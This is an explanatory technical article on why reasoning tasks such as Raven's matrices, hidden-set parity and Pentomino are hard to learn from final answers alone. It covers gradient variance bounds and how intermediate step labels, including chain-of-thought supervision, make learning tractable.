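# Learning reasoning tasks whose intermediate subgoals are not specified

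## What are unspecified subgoals in a reasoning task?

Raven's Progressive Matrices are picture puzzles that the psychologist John C. Raven introduced in the 1930s to measure abstract reasoning in people. Machine learning researchers now use them too, because they are a small example of a common difficulty. The learner is given the right answer to every puzzle but not the steps that lead to it, so it has to work out the smaller problems along the way, called subgoals, for itself.

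In a simple puzzle, a three-by-three grid holds eight pictures, each of a single shape, and an empty cell at the bottom right. The top row shows a white triangle, a white square and a white pentagon, each a little larger than the one before. The middle row shows a grey square, a grey pentagon and a grey triangle, again increasing in size. The bottom row starts with a black pentagon and a slightly larger black triangle. Eight candidates for the empty cell appear below the grid. Colour stays the same along a row, size goes up one step at a time, and every row contains the same three shapes in some order, so the missing picture is a black square one step larger than the triangle, which is candidate 5. The other seven candidates include a black square of the wrong size and a grey square of the right size.

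To find the answer, a solver has to locate the object in each panel, read its shape, size and colour, infer a rule for each attribute from the two complete rows, and apply those rules to the third. The training data include none of these steps. Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2022), in *Deep Learning Methods for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, write a puzzle as a pair (X, y), where X is the set of sixteen images and y is a number from 1 to 8. Here y is 5, the number of the correct panel, which a blind guess matches one time in eight.

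Most puzzles in use are harder than this one. Raven's original set had only 60, far too few to train a network, so researchers wrote programs that generate them. One result is RAVEN, a 2019 collection of 70,000 puzzles in seven layouts, with up to nine objects in a panel. Its rules act on the number, position, type, size and colour of the objects, and there are four of them:

- *constant*: the value stays the same along the row;
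- *progression*: the value rises or falls by one or two steps from panel to panel;
- *arithmetic*: the third panel's value is the sum or the difference of the first two;
- *distribute three*: the same three values appear in every row, in a different order.

An average RAVEN puzzle combines 6.29 rules, by Małkiński and Mańdziuk's count.

### The basic terms

A *subgoal* is an intermediate result that makes the final answer easier to compute. Two examples are that the top-left panel holds a triangle and that size increases one step at a time. A true fact about the pictures is not a subgoal if it doesn't help find the answer. For example, RAVEN's generator also rotates objects by a random angle, but no rule depends on the angle, so a network that learned to read it perfectly would be no closer to choosing panel 5. *Learning Abstract Visual Reasoning via Task Decomposition* (Kwiatkowski and Krawiec,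 2024) therefore leaves the angle out of the properties its system predicts.

An *intermediate target* is a subgoal label that the model learns to predict, such as the tag "triangle" for the top-left panel. In *final-answer supervision*, the model receives only the final answer, or only feedback on whether its own answer was right. *End-to-end learning* means training the whole system, from pixels to chosen panel, without intermediate targets.

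The learner is usually a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as an image into an output such as a score for each candidate. A loss is a number that measures how far the output is from the label. Gradient descent calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats the process many times. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer or a series of actions, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to a high reward.

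Final-answer supervision is also common in the training of language models, where it is called outcome supervision. *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the reward as 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not, with 0 for everything the model wrote before the end. A whole solution therefore receives a single number, which doesn't show where an error occurred. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) reports that most reinforcement learning for reasoning still relies only on such rewards.

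A model can learn to write out its reasoning without supervision on that reasoning. A *chain of thought* is a sequence of intermediate tokens (words or pieces of words) that a language model writes before its answer. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) compares training methods that all produce one, some with feedback on the steps and some with feedback on the answer only. Feedback on the steps is called process supervision, which *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) defines as a separate reward for each step, whereas outcome supervision reveals only the total reward. Process supervision is close to setting intermediate targets, but the grader scores steps that the model has already written, so nobody has to list them in advance. The grader does have to recognise a bad step, which a check of the final answer cannot do. *Let's Verify Step by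 Step* (2023) names this as the main weakness of final-answer checking, because solutions that reach the correct result through incorrect reasoning pass as correct.

### Who knows what the subgoals are?

How much help a learner can get depends on what its designers know about the subgoals. The designers may know the subgoals and have labels for them, they may know the subgoals but have no labels, or it may be that nobody has specified the subgoals.

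In RAVEN, the subgoals are known and labelled. A program draws each puzzle from a symbolic description that records the shape, size and colour of every object, so the labels need no extra annotation. Real data rarely come with such labels. Labels for human-readable concepts in images are expensive, as *A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations* (2026) notes, and generating them with a pretrained model is cheaper but can give unreliable labels for individual images.

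Subgoals can be known but unlabelled, as in NVSA, the system that Hersche, Zeqiri and colleagues (2022) describe in *A Neuro-vector-symbolic Architecture for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices*. The designers gave it the possible rules and a fixed vocabulary of five types, six sizes, ten colours and 22 positions. In the main version, they didn't label what each image contains, so the vision part had to learn which pictures count as triangles. *Systematic Abductive Reasoning via Diverse Relation Representations in Vector-symbolic Architecture* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares results with and without such labels on I-RAVEN, a version of the RAVEN dataset with fairer wrong answers. NVSA scores 88.1% without attribute labels and 99.0% with them, while the paper's own system, Rel-SAR, scores 98.0% and 98.1%, so how much the labels help depends on the rest of the system.

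Neither of these results shows a system learning from final answers alone. Both papers call the version without attribute labels "end-to-end", but both systems still receive the correct rule for each attribute during training. That rule is an intermediate target by the definition above, and it gives the systems a lot of help.

Subgoals in a reasoning task are unspecified when nobody has named them and the learner has to work them out for itself. Kwiatkowski and Krawiec write at the start of their paper that abstract reasoning often depends on subgoals "not specified upfront". Their own method handles an easier case, in which the subgoals come from object properties that RAVEN already labels. It trains a network to predict these properties for the missing panel, then picks the candidate that matches best. Their conclusion acknowledges that the subgoals were available in the benchmark and leaves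 the automatic synthesis of subgoals to future work.

A network trained purely end to end faces the hard problem of learning whatever intermediate results it needs without being given targets for them. Sometimes this works. In the comparison that Sun and colleagues print, a network called SCL reaches 95.0% on I-RAVEN, and Małkiński and Mańdziuk list it as training on the answer loss only. An earlier network, WReN, reaches 23.8%. Much of that difference presumably comes from the architecture, where designers can also put hints about the steps, so a network trained without intermediate targets may still have had quite a lot of help.

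### Three ways to supply an intermediate target

When a subgoal has labels, training can use them as targets alongside the answer, as a gate before the answer, or as steps written out before the answer.

An *auxiliary loss* puts them beside the answer. Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, generated a large set of Raven-style puzzles, each from between one and four triples such as [progression, shape, colour]. They asked the network for two outputs: the correct panel, and a string of twelve bits that marks which objects, attributes and relations occur in the puzzle. A puzzle with a progression in the colour of shapes and another in their number gets the string 101100010000, with ones for shape, colour, number and progression. Training then minimises

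total loss = answer loss + β × target loss,

where β sets how much the extra prediction matters; at β = 0 only the final answer counts. The hope is that a network which must recognise a progression will build internal features that also help it choose the panel. Nothing forces it to use them. The two outputs can draw on different features, and a network could name the relation correctly and then choose the panel on other grounds.

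A *bottleneck* rules out that possibility by making the answer depend on the input only through a list of concepts. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) gives the standard form, ŷ = f(g(x)), where g maps an input x, such as a knee X-ray, to concepts such as bone spurs, and f maps the concepts to a prediction, such as the severity of arthritis. Designers can train g first and then fit f to its outputs, or train both together with a weight that balances accuracy on the concepts against accuracy on the answer. However, f cannot legitimately use information that the concepts leave out, even if it would improve the prediction. Kwiatkowski and Krawiec's solver is a bottleneck because it chooses a panel by comparing predicted properties.

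The remaining option is a *sequence of steps written before the answer*, which suits language models because they produce text one token at a time. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) describes the usual method, which is to join the input, the intermediate results and the final answer into one sequence and train the model to predict each next item after the input. During training, the model is given the correct earlier steps when it predicts the next one. At test time it has only the steps it has generated, so an early mistake can make everything after it wrong. Unlike with a strict bottleneck, the model can usually still access the original input when it answers, so it may use the written steps or bypass them.

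### Parity

Raven puzzles require both vision and reasoning, which makes it hard to tell why a network fails. The *parity* task requires no vision. Its input is a string of bits, and the answer is whether a chosen set of positions contains an odd or even number of ones.

If the string is 1011 and the chosen set is positions 1, 2 and 4, the chosen bits are 1, 0 and 1. They include two ones, so the answer is "even". Flipping any one of these three bits changes the answer to "odd", while flipping the bit at position 3 has no effect. The learner sees many strings with their answers but isn't told which positions count.

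The subgoals here are the parities of smaller groups of bits. The bits at positions 1 and 2 have an odd sum, and adding the bit at position 4 makes the total even. Starting with positions 2 and 4 and adding position 1 last would work just as well, so a task can have several good sets of subgoals. Wies and colleagues combine the relevant bits in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on until one result remains.

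Other researchers study a version with no hidden set, where every bit counts and the difficulty is handling longer strings. The natural steps there are the parity of the bits read so far. In *Your Context Is Not an Array* (2024), the model writes this parity after each bit, so for 1011 it writes 1, 1, 0, 1, where 1 means odd.

Intermediate targets also differ in how much of the solution they reveal. In the hidden-set version, whoever writes the label "parity of positions 1 and 2" must already know that those positions are in the set, and a learner that gets this label for many strings can work that out too. The tag "triangle" in a Raven puzzle reveals much less, since the solver still has to infer the rule.

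### What "learnable" can mean

People say that a network "can't learn" a task when they mean quite different things.

A model may be unable to *represent* the solution, meaning that no setting of its weights would compute the right answers. For parity, this question is still partly open for transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. *ALTA* (2024) presents a compiler that turns small programs into transformer weights, and includes a construction that computes parity for strings of any length with a finite set of weights. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) reports that, as of February 2026, it was still unknown whether a single-layer transformer could compute parity. A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token it produces, so writing out steps lets it do more computation and changes what it can represent.

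They may mean that the data do not *identify* the solution, so that several solutions fit all the examples. Four-bit parity does not have this problem. There are sixteen possible sets of positions, counting the empty one, and the answers for the four strings 1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001 determine which set is correct. How well the data distinguish rival solutions sets a lower limit on a task's *sample complexity*, the number of training examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy.

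RAVEN's labels are poor at distinguishing reasoning from a shortcut. In most of its puzzles, the correct panel is the one that shares the most attributes with the other candidates, so a network can succeed without looking at the grid. Małkiński and Mańdziuk report that models that see only the eight candidates score almost perfectly on RAVEN but at chance on I-RAVEN, which removes this pattern. More puzzles of the same kind would not have helped, because the shortcut would fit their labels too.

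Or they may mean that *training does not find* the solution, even though the weights for it exist and the examples single it out. The classic example is parity over a hidden set of bits. Wies and colleagues could not get a standard transformer to learn the 32-bit version from final answers, although 32 well-chosen strings with their answers are enough to identify the set. The problem is milder when every bit counts. *ALTA* reports that transformers given ordinary training on final answers handled some strings longer than those in the training data, but not strings with more ones, even though the architecture can represent a solution that handles both.

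## Why is a task hard to learn from final answers alone?

Parity for two bits, also known as XOR, is small enough to write out in full:

| First bit | Second bit | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | even |
| 0 | 1 | odd |
| 1 | 0 | odd |
| 1 | 1 | even |

A learner that looks only at the first bit learns nothing about the answer. When that bit is 0, the answer is "even" in one row and "odd" in the other, and the same is true when it is 1. The second bit alone is just as uninformative, so neither bit is correlated with the answer, even though the two together determine it.

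The same thing happens when the answer is the parity of a hidden set of k bits. Unless the learner uses exactly the right set, it does no better than a coin flip, even if it is wrong about only one position. Suppose the hidden set is positions 1, 2 and 4 of a four-bit string. If the learner misses position 4, its answer is right only when that bit is 0, which is true for 8 of the 16 strings. If it instead includes position 3 by mistake, its answer is right only when bit 3 is 0, which is also 8 of the 16.

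In most tasks, a partial solution predicts the answer better than chance. For example, any single bit predicts whether most of three random bits are ones 75% of the time, so a learner can start there and improve. Gradient descent depends on this kind of partial success, and it can build up some functions one term at a time. Partial solutions don't help with parity, which is whether the number of ones is odd or even, as long as ones and zeros are equally common. If only a quarter of the bits were ones, the first bit would be a useful clue to the parity of two bits, which would be odd 25% of the time when the first bit is 0 and 75% of the time when it is 1.

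### Why the gradient contains so little information

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, worked out what this does to gradient descent. At any setting of the weights, each possible hidden set has its own gradient, and so its own direction for the next change to the weights. Learning requires these gradients to differ, because otherwise the weights move the same way whichever set is the true one. The paper measures how much they differ by their variance, which is the average squared distance between the gradient for a randomly chosen target and the mean gradient over all targets. The bound is

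variance ≤ G² / |H|,

where |H| is the number of possible targets and G² is an upper limit on the average squared size of the derivative of the network's output with respect to its weights. It holds when the possible targets are all uncorrelated with one another. Parities meet this condition, because any two different ones agree on exactly half of all strings.

The proof is short when the loss is squared error. Suppose the answers are +1 and −1, p(x) is the network's output for input x, h(x) is the right answer, and g(x) is the derivative of the output with respect to the weights. The gradient is then the average of p(x)g(x) minus the average of h(x)g(x). Only the second average depends on the target, and it is the correlation between the target and g. Uncorrelated targets behave like perpendicular directions, so the squared correlations of g with all the targets add up to at most G², just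 as an arrow of fixed length can't point strongly along a thousand perpendicular directions at once. Dividing by the number of targets gives the bound.

A 10-bit string has 1,024 possible hidden sets, so the variance is at most G²/1,024, and the gradient for a typical set differs from the mean by at most about 3% of G. With 30 bits there are about a billion possible sets, and this bound falls to about 0.003% of G. Training normally estimates the gradient from a batch of examples, and the error of that estimate shrinks only with the square root of the batch size. By a rough calculation, a batch would need about a billion examples for the error to be as small as the part of the gradient that depends on the hidden set.

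The paper's experiment fits this. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on random parities, with ten hidden units for every input bit. A layer that wide can represent any parity of the bits. Accuracy after a fixed amount of training fell as the strings got longer, and at around 30 bits the network did no better than guessing in any reasonable time. The bound applies to any architecture, so adding layers or units doesn't avoid it unless G grows exponentially with the number of bits.

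The examples do identify the hidden set. Each one gives a linear equation about which positions belong to the set, and Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving such equations, finds a 30-bit set from a few dozen random examples. But the information in the individual examples almost cancels out when gradient descent averages over many of them.

The size of the hidden set also matters. If the set always has three positions, a 30-bit string allows only 4,060 possible sets, so the bound is far weaker. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, prove a general version of this result for gradient descent with averaged gradients and a little random noise. With a reasonable amount of computation, this method can learn the parity of k randomly chosen bits if k stays fixed as the strings get longer, but not if k grows with them.

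### When every part is easy and the whole is not

Parity over 30 bits is an extreme case. Much simpler reasoning can be hard to learn when a network also has to recognise what is in a picture, as in a Raven puzzle.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues built a simple task of this kind. Each input is k black-and-white pictures, each 28 by 28 pixels and containing one straight line. An upward slope counts as +1 and a downward slope as −1. The final answer is the product of the k values, which is +1 if the number of downward lines is even and −1 if it is odd. One network scores each picture separately, and a second network turns the k scores into an answer.

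They trained this system end to end, and also with an auxiliary loss for the slope of each line, a method they call decomposition. With the slope labels, training quickly found a good solution for groups of up to four pictures. End-to-end training worked for one or two pictures but failed completely at three, even after 20,000 steps, compared with 2,500 for decomposition. Both halves of the task are easy to learn separately. But when several pictures determine the answer together, an upward line in the first picture goes with +1 half the time and −1 half the time, like a single bit in the XOR table.

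To explain the failure, the paper proves a second bound for an idealised version of the task, which replaces the pictures with random numbers and the slope with a simple linear rule. In this version, the variance of the gradient is at most G² times a quantity of the order of (√(k log d / d))^k, where k is the number of pictures and d is the number of pixels in each. This quantity shrinks quickly as k grows, but for three pictures of 784 pixels it is about 0.004, ignoring the constant that the formula leaves out. That isn't tiny, and the bound for 10-bit parity is lower, so the theorem alone doesn't show that training had to fail at three pictures.

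Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues provided more direct evidence by estimating a signal-to-noise ratio for the gradient in the last layer of the picture network. The signal is the squared size of the average correlation between the right answer and the derivative of the output, and the noise is how much that correlation varies from example to example. With end-to-end training, the ratio became extremely small from three pictures onwards, which is where learning broke down. Sampling noise and even the rounding errors of computer arithmetic can hide a signal that weak. Because they measured the ratio only at the starting weights, the results explain why training doesn't get going but give little information about what would happen later.

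Extra labels can also help by reducing noise in the gradient. In another experiment in the paper, a network reads a news item and divides money among k stocks. Exactly one stock is sure to rise, and the others go up or down at random. The network can learn from the profit on all the stocks or from a label that names the right one. The average gradient is the same either way, but at the start of training its variance is roughly k times larger with profit, because the random movements of the other stocks add noise. For large k, the network trained on profit could not catch up with the one trained on labels in a reasonable time.

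Glasmachers (2017), in *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, found that parts of a network can slow each other's training even when the task is unrelated to parity. The experiment used modules with 94 weights each, trained to reproduce one of ten symbols after passing it through a layer of four units. One module is easy to train, but in chains of up to four, each extra module multiplied the number of passes through the data needed for training by about ten. With five modules, eight of ten runs still hadn't succeeded after a billion gradient computations.

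Glasmachers then put the same modules on top of a network that recognises handwritten digits with 99.3% accuracy. With one extra module, accuracy was still close to 99%, though training took longer. With two modules, only three of ten runs learned to recognise all ten digits, and with three modules, only one run did. With four, the system learned nothing and its weights hardly moved. The gradient for any module depends on all the modules after it, so it doesn't point in a useful direction while those later modules are still random. Starting the digit network with well-tuned filters didn't help either, because the four modules above it were still untrained.

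A different kind of interference occurred in a planning task, where a simulated robot had to choose five moves in advance on a small grid. One module predicted the effect of each move and another chose the moves. Training both together succeeded in 47 of 100 runs. In the other 53, the robot settled on turning on the spot, which avoids penalties, so it never collected the experience that the prediction module needed. Each module learned reliably without the other, and training the prediction module first, on random moves, solved the problem.

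Glasmachers admits that these examples are somewhat contrived, and the tenfold growth probably results more from the copying modules than from end-to-end learning in general. These modules combine a narrow layer with units that tend to shrink gradients, and they lack the normalisation and shortcut connections common in deep networks.

### What the parity proof does not cover

The variance bound applies to the gradient at one setting of the weights, averaged over all possible inputs. Showing that training fails requires further assumptions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues mention one in a footnote, that every gradient contains a small error, possibly far below the precision of the computer. Abbe and Sandon point out that the 2017 paper does not prove that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, fails on parity. Stochastic gradient descent changes the weights after each example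 or small batch, whereas full gradient descent averages over all the data first.

Abbe and Sandon do prove that full gradient descent fails. Their theorem covers any network of reasonable size and any starting weights, provided that training adds a small amount of noise to each step. If training runs for fewer than 2^(n/10) steps, where n is the number of bits, accuracy stays almost exactly at 50%. The theorem applies only when n is large enough. For 300 bits it rules out success within about a billion steps, but for 30 bits the formula would cover fewer than eight, so the failure at 30 bits is an experimental finding and not a consequence of this theorem.

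They also prove that stochastic gradient descent can learn parity if it uses one example at a time and starts from specially built weights. These weights don't depend on the hidden set. They make the network work like a small computer, in which some parts run an ordinary learning algorithm and each gradient update writes a result to memory. This works because an update from one example preserves that example's details, while averaging over many examples mixes them together.

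*On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) refined this result by showing that what training can learn depends on how finely the computer records the gradient relative to the number of examples it averages, not on batch size alone. If the rounding step is smaller than 1/(8b), where b is the batch size, a suitably built model can recover individual examples from the average and imitate any method that learns from examples. Ten binary digits are enough for a batch of 100, and 23 are enough for full gradient descent on a million examples. With coarse rounding and large batches, training can do no more than a method that receives only approximate averages, and such methods can't learn parity efficiently.

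These results rule out the general claim that neural networks trained by stochastic gradient descent can't learn parity. They don't provide a practical way to learn it, because the special starting weights have a conventional algorithm built into them, and anyone who could construct the weights could run the algorithm directly. For ordinary random starting weights, Abbe and Sandon only conjecture that training fails on targets that have almost no correlation with what a random network computes.

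The proofs also require a large family of possible targets. If the designers know which bits count, they can choose a network suited to those bits. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a suitable recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time, can learn the parity of all the bits. Many reasoning tasks have one fixed rule and no obvious family of uncorrelated alternatives, so we can't use the parity bound to decide whether final answers are enough to learn them.

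### The Pentomino task

For a while, one such task seemed impossible to learn without intermediate targets. In *Knowledge Matters*, Gülçehre and Bengio (2016) wanted to test the idea that people learn difficult concepts largely because other people give them hints. They made 64-by-64-pixel images, each containing three small shapes called pentominoes, rotated by multiples of 90 degrees and sometimes doubled in size. The task was to decide whether all three shapes in an image were of the same kind, out of ten possible kinds.

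The methods tested were support vector machines, nearest neighbours, decision trees, random forests, ordinary fully connected networks, convolutional networks and several networks pretrained on unlabelled images. With up to 80,000 training examples, nearly all stayed at about 50% error on new images, which is chance. The best generic network, which used an unusual type of unit, reached 31.9% error.

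They also designed a two-stage network that divides the image into 64 squares, so that each shape falls inside one square. The first stage looks at each square separately and has 11 outputs, enough for the ten kinds of shape and an empty square. The second stage combines the outputs and answers the question. Gülçehre and Bengio trained it both with labels for the shape in each square and without them. The test errors were:

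| Network | 20,000 examples | 40,000 examples | 80,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fully connected | 49.3% | 49.9% | 50.1% |
| Two-stage, final answers only | 48.6% | 36.0% | 12.4% |
| Two-stage, with shape labels | 30.7% | 3.1% | 0.01% |

A larger two-stage network, after an extensive search for good settings, reached 6.7% with 80,000 examples and no shape labels. The labels therefore made a big difference, but the network's structure helped a lot even without them. The two-stage network uses the same weights for every square, so it doesn't have to learn from the examples that the same shape can appear in any square, as a fully connected network does.

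The two-stage network also depended on a rescaling step between the stages, which gives each unit's output a mean of zero and a standard spread across the batch. Without this step, the network performed at chance even with the shape labels. In a separate test on a stream of new images, a version with rescaling that was trained on final answers reached 27.5% error after about a million images. A similar version without rescaling was still at 50.1% after 1.6 million.

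The network also didn't need the labels throughout training. In one experiment, Gülçehre and Bengio used them for a single pass through 40,000 examples, which left the network with 39% test error, and then trained it on final answers only. Test error reached zero by the 18th further pass. The network could learn the rest of the task from final answers because the labels had given it a good starting point that final answers alone had not provided.

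Gülçehre and Bengio call the points where training got stuck "effective local minima", a deliberately loose term for any point from which the optimiser can't reach a better solution in reasonable time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider the Pentomino experiment conceptually similar to their own task with lines, but they think uninformative and noisy gradients, not local minima, cause the difficulty in their task.

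Two years later, the task turned out not to need shape labels or a two-stage design. Ramapuram and Webb (2018), in *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning*, trained a small fully connected network on final answers and got about 1% error with 80,000 examples. With a larger training set of 486,000, they report solving the task completely. Their network had 98.5% fewer weights than the earlier one, and it relied on four general techniques:

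- batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network across each batch;
- Adam, an optimiser that adapts the size of the step for each weight;
- exponential linear units, a smoother type of unit;
- Xavier initialisation, which matches the size of the random starting weights to the size of each layer.

None of these is specific to pentominoes. Batch normalisation is very similar to the rescaling step that was so important in the earlier network, but it is a standard component. Ramapuram and Webb also rebuilt the earlier network and found that it too made progress on final answers if it was trained for more than 1,000 passes through the data. Some of the original runs may have failed only because training stopped too soon.

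### A harder replacement

Ramapuram and Webb then proposed a more difficult task, All-Pairs. In the version they studied most, an image contains eight symbols of four kinds (circles, lines, crosses and angles) in random positions. The answer is "true" if the symbols can form pairs of the same kind with none left over. This is a form of parity, because the symbols pair up exactly when each kind occurs an even number of times. It is less severe than the hidden-set version, since a single kind with an odd count makes the answer "false".

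After training on up to 100 million images, ResNet-34, a widely used image recognition network with 21 million weights, had an average accuracy of 78.8%. A Relational Network, which compares every pair of locations in an image, did better at 86.7%, while two networks from the VGG family stayed near 50%. A simple convolutional network learned to recognise the symbols perfectly from 350,000 examples, so recognising them was not the obstacle. A practised person made one mistake in 100 images and took eight or nine seconds per image.

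Their own network, TypeNet, has fewer than a million weights and reached 100% in all ten runs. At each location in the image, it calculates how well the contents match a set of learned types, then adds up the results over the whole image. This gives something like a count of each kind of symbol, which later layers use to find the answer. TypeNet also solved the versions with ten and twelve symbols, but no network they tried fully solved the version with fourteen symbols of seven kinds.

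### How much of the difficulty is in the task?

When end-to-end training fails, it fails with a particular network, optimiser, amount of data and training time. Changing these without giving the learner any information about the steps can show how much of the difficulty comes from the task itself. The Pentomino task became easy after such changes, so most of its difficulty came from the training methods of the time.

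Parity over a large random set doesn't become easy in this way. The variance bound holds for every architecture, and a better optimiser that still uses averaged gradients would barely help, because those gradients contain almost no information about the set. But the task is hard only for a certain kind of learner, since Gaussian elimination solves it quickly.

The task with lines is harder to classify. In theory, the signal shrinks as the number of pictures grows, whatever the network, but this doesn't imply that three pictures should be too many. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used a fairly standard design. The history of Pentomino suggests that normalisation, a different optimiser or longer training might have moved the limit to four or five pictures, though these changes probably wouldn't have removed it.

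In All-Pairs, the architecture determined whether a network learned the task, but it isn't clear that this counts as learning from final answers alone. Ramapuram and Webb designed TypeNet after checking that a simple network could solve the task if given the number of symbols of each kind. TypeNet received no symbol labels or counts and had to learn what to look for in the image, but the idea that counting would be a useful subgoal came from its designers.

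## How much easier is learning when the steps are supplied?

A network that cannot learn hidden-set parity through ordinary training learns it quickly when given labels for the intermediate steps. Wies and colleagues proved this for a simple recurrent network and then tested it on transformers. In their version of the task, the hidden set always contains half of the bits.

Suppose the hidden positions in an 8-bit string are 1, 3, 4 and 6, and the input is 10110010. The bits at those positions are 1, 1, 1 and 0. The first label is the parity of positions 1 and 3, which hold two ones, so it is 0 for even. The second is the parity of positions 4 and 6, which hold a single one, so it is 1 for odd. Combining 0 and 1 gives the final answer, 1, because the hidden positions hold three ones, an odd number. During training, the network receives the input followed by 0, 1 and 1, and learns to predict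 those last three values.

Longer strings need more rounds of pairing. A 32-bit string has 16 hidden bits and needs 15 steps, and a 256-bit string needs 127.

### Why each step is easy

Every step depends on only two earlier values, however long the string is. The parity of two bits also has a simple formula. If s is their sum, 2s² − 4s + 1 equals 1 when s is 0 or 2 (even) and −1 when s is 1 (odd).

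Wies and colleagues combine this with an existing theorem about what recurrent networks can learn. In the theorem, the resources needed for learning grow exponentially with the number of values that a step depends on and with the degree of its formula, but only polynomially with the length of the sequence. Each pair parity depends on two values and has a formula of degree two, so the resources needed grow only polynomially with the length. If the network has to give the answer in a single step, that step depends on half of all the bits, and the resources given by the theorem grow exponentially.

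During training, the network receives the correct result of every earlier step, a method called teacher forcing. At test time it has to use its own results, so mistakes could still build up. The proof shows that the final answer can be wrong only if at least one step would fail even when given correct earlier results. Otherwise, each result the network produces is correct, so the next step gets the same input as it would in training. The probability of at least one step failing this way is at most the sum of the steps' error rates, so three steps with 1% error each give at most 3% error in the answer.

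This guarantee weakens as the chain grows. For the 127 steps of a 256-bit string, a 1% error rate per step would put the limit on the overall error rate above 100%, which guarantees nothing. Guaranteeing 99% overall accuracy would require an error rate below about 0.008% at each step.

### What the theorem concludes

With labels for the steps, the network can reach any desired accuracy, and its size, the number of training examples and the number of weight updates all grow polynomially with the number of bits. Without the labels, error stays close to 50% unless the number of updates is exponential. The result for training without labels relies on the finding by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues that the gradients are nearly uninformative.

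That half has the limits described in the previous section. Kim and Suzuki (2024) add in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* that the proof works only for certain small errors in the gradient, of the kind an adversary would choose.

Here too, a polynomial bound can be enormous. By the formula in the appendix, the number of updates that guarantees success grows roughly as the 48th power of the sequence length. For 8-bit strings, that would be about 10^48 updates, whereas the transformer in the experiment needed 79. The theorem is useful for understanding growth, not for estimating training time.

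### From parity to every efficient computation

The positive result extends to any yes-or-no function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time. A circuit of simple logic gates, such as AND and OR, can do the same calculation, with a number of gates that grows polynomially with the input length. Each gate depends on a few earlier values, so its output can serve as a label, like the parity of a pair. A network given every gate's output during training can then learn the whole function.

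The negative result also becomes stronger, because it now rules out every polynomial-time learning algorithm, not only gradient descent. Parity can't be used to show this, since Gaussian elimination learns it quickly from final answers. Wies and colleagues instead assume, as cryptographers do, that some functions are quick to compute with a secret key but look random to anyone without it. A polynomial-time algorithm that learned to predict such a function better than chance would contradict that assumption. A different assumption, about how hard it is to analyse random logical formulas, leads to the same conclusion.

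Nobody has proved either assumption. A proof would show that P does not equal NP, because if P equalled NP, an efficient algorithm could find a small circuit that fits the training data.

### The experiment

Wies and colleagues trained transformers the size of BERT-base, a widely used language model with 12 layers, on strings of 8 to 256 bits. They counted a task as learned once accuracy on new strings passed 60%. The exact threshold made little difference, because accuracy usually stayed at chance for a long time and then quickly rose above 95%. The average numbers of updates were:

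| Bits | With step labels | Final answers only |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 79 | 185 |
| 10 | not reported | 843 |
| 12 | not reported | 4,049 |
| 14 | not reported | 31,160 |
| 16 | 333 | 211,660 |
| 18 | not reported | 1.5 million |
| 32 | 1,480 | not learned after 2 million |
| 64 | 11,000 | not learned after 100,000 |
| 128 | 58,330 | not learned after 100,000 |
| 256 | 720,160 | not learned after 100,000 |

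The shorter strings give better evidence of exponential growth than the more striking 32-bit result. With final answers only, adding two bits multiplied the number of updates needed by about five for the shortest strings and by about seven for longer ones. If that growth continued, 32 bits would take around a trillion updates, so a run of two million had little chance of success.

With labels, the number of updates needed grew much more slowly, by a factor of four to twelve each time the string length doubled. Long strings were still hard, though. After 100,000 updates, the network was almost perfect on 128-bit strings but still at chance on 256-bit strings.

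### Who can write the labels?

The main objection to these results is that whoever writes the labels must already know the hidden set. There are about 601 million ways to choose 16 positions out of 32, but the first step label is the parity of one of 496 pairs. Each random example rules out about half of the wrong pairs, so after 20 examples the chance that any wrong pair still fits is about 0.05%. Later steps are similar, with at most 1,035 pairs each. The labels replace one large search with 15 small ones, so a short program could use them to find the hidden set without a neural network.

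The cryptographic case is even clearer, because if the key is built into the circuit, the gates' outputs can reveal what the cipher is meant to hide.

So the theorem applies when somebody can carry out the steps on the training examples and wants a model to do the same on new ones, but it doesn't help with a task whose steps nobody knows. Wies and colleagues have maths word problems in mind, where people can write out solutions but couldn't write a program that solves every problem. A worked solution to one word problem also reveals much less about the next one than a pair parity reveals about the hidden set.

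Wies and colleagues leave open whether a fixed number of labels would be enough for strings of any length. This seems unlikely if the labels are parities of hidden bits, because at least one step would still have to combine more bits as strings got longer. But a single label could be enough if it were the number of ones among the hidden bits. Changing any hidden bit from 0 to 1 raises this count by one, so every hidden bit is correlated with it, and the count determines the parity. The choice of subgoal can therefore matter more than the number of labels.

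### Parity with a one-layer transformer

Kim and Suzuki proved a similar result for a very simple transformer. The transformer has a built-in function that computes the parity of two values, so for each step it only has to learn which two earlier values to use. With teacher forcing, one update is enough to learn this, provided the number of examples grows slightly faster than the square of the number of bits.

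The proof shows how the labels help. If even is written as +1 and odd as −1, the parity of two values is their product. At first, the transformer pays equal attention to all earlier values, and the gradient for a step contains averages of the step's label multiplied by two of those values. For the right pair, this product is +1 in every example, because the label is the product of the pair. For any other pair, it is +1 in about half the examples and −1 in the rest, so the average is close to zero. The labels provide the strong correlation that final answers lack, and one large update moves the attention to the right pair at every step.

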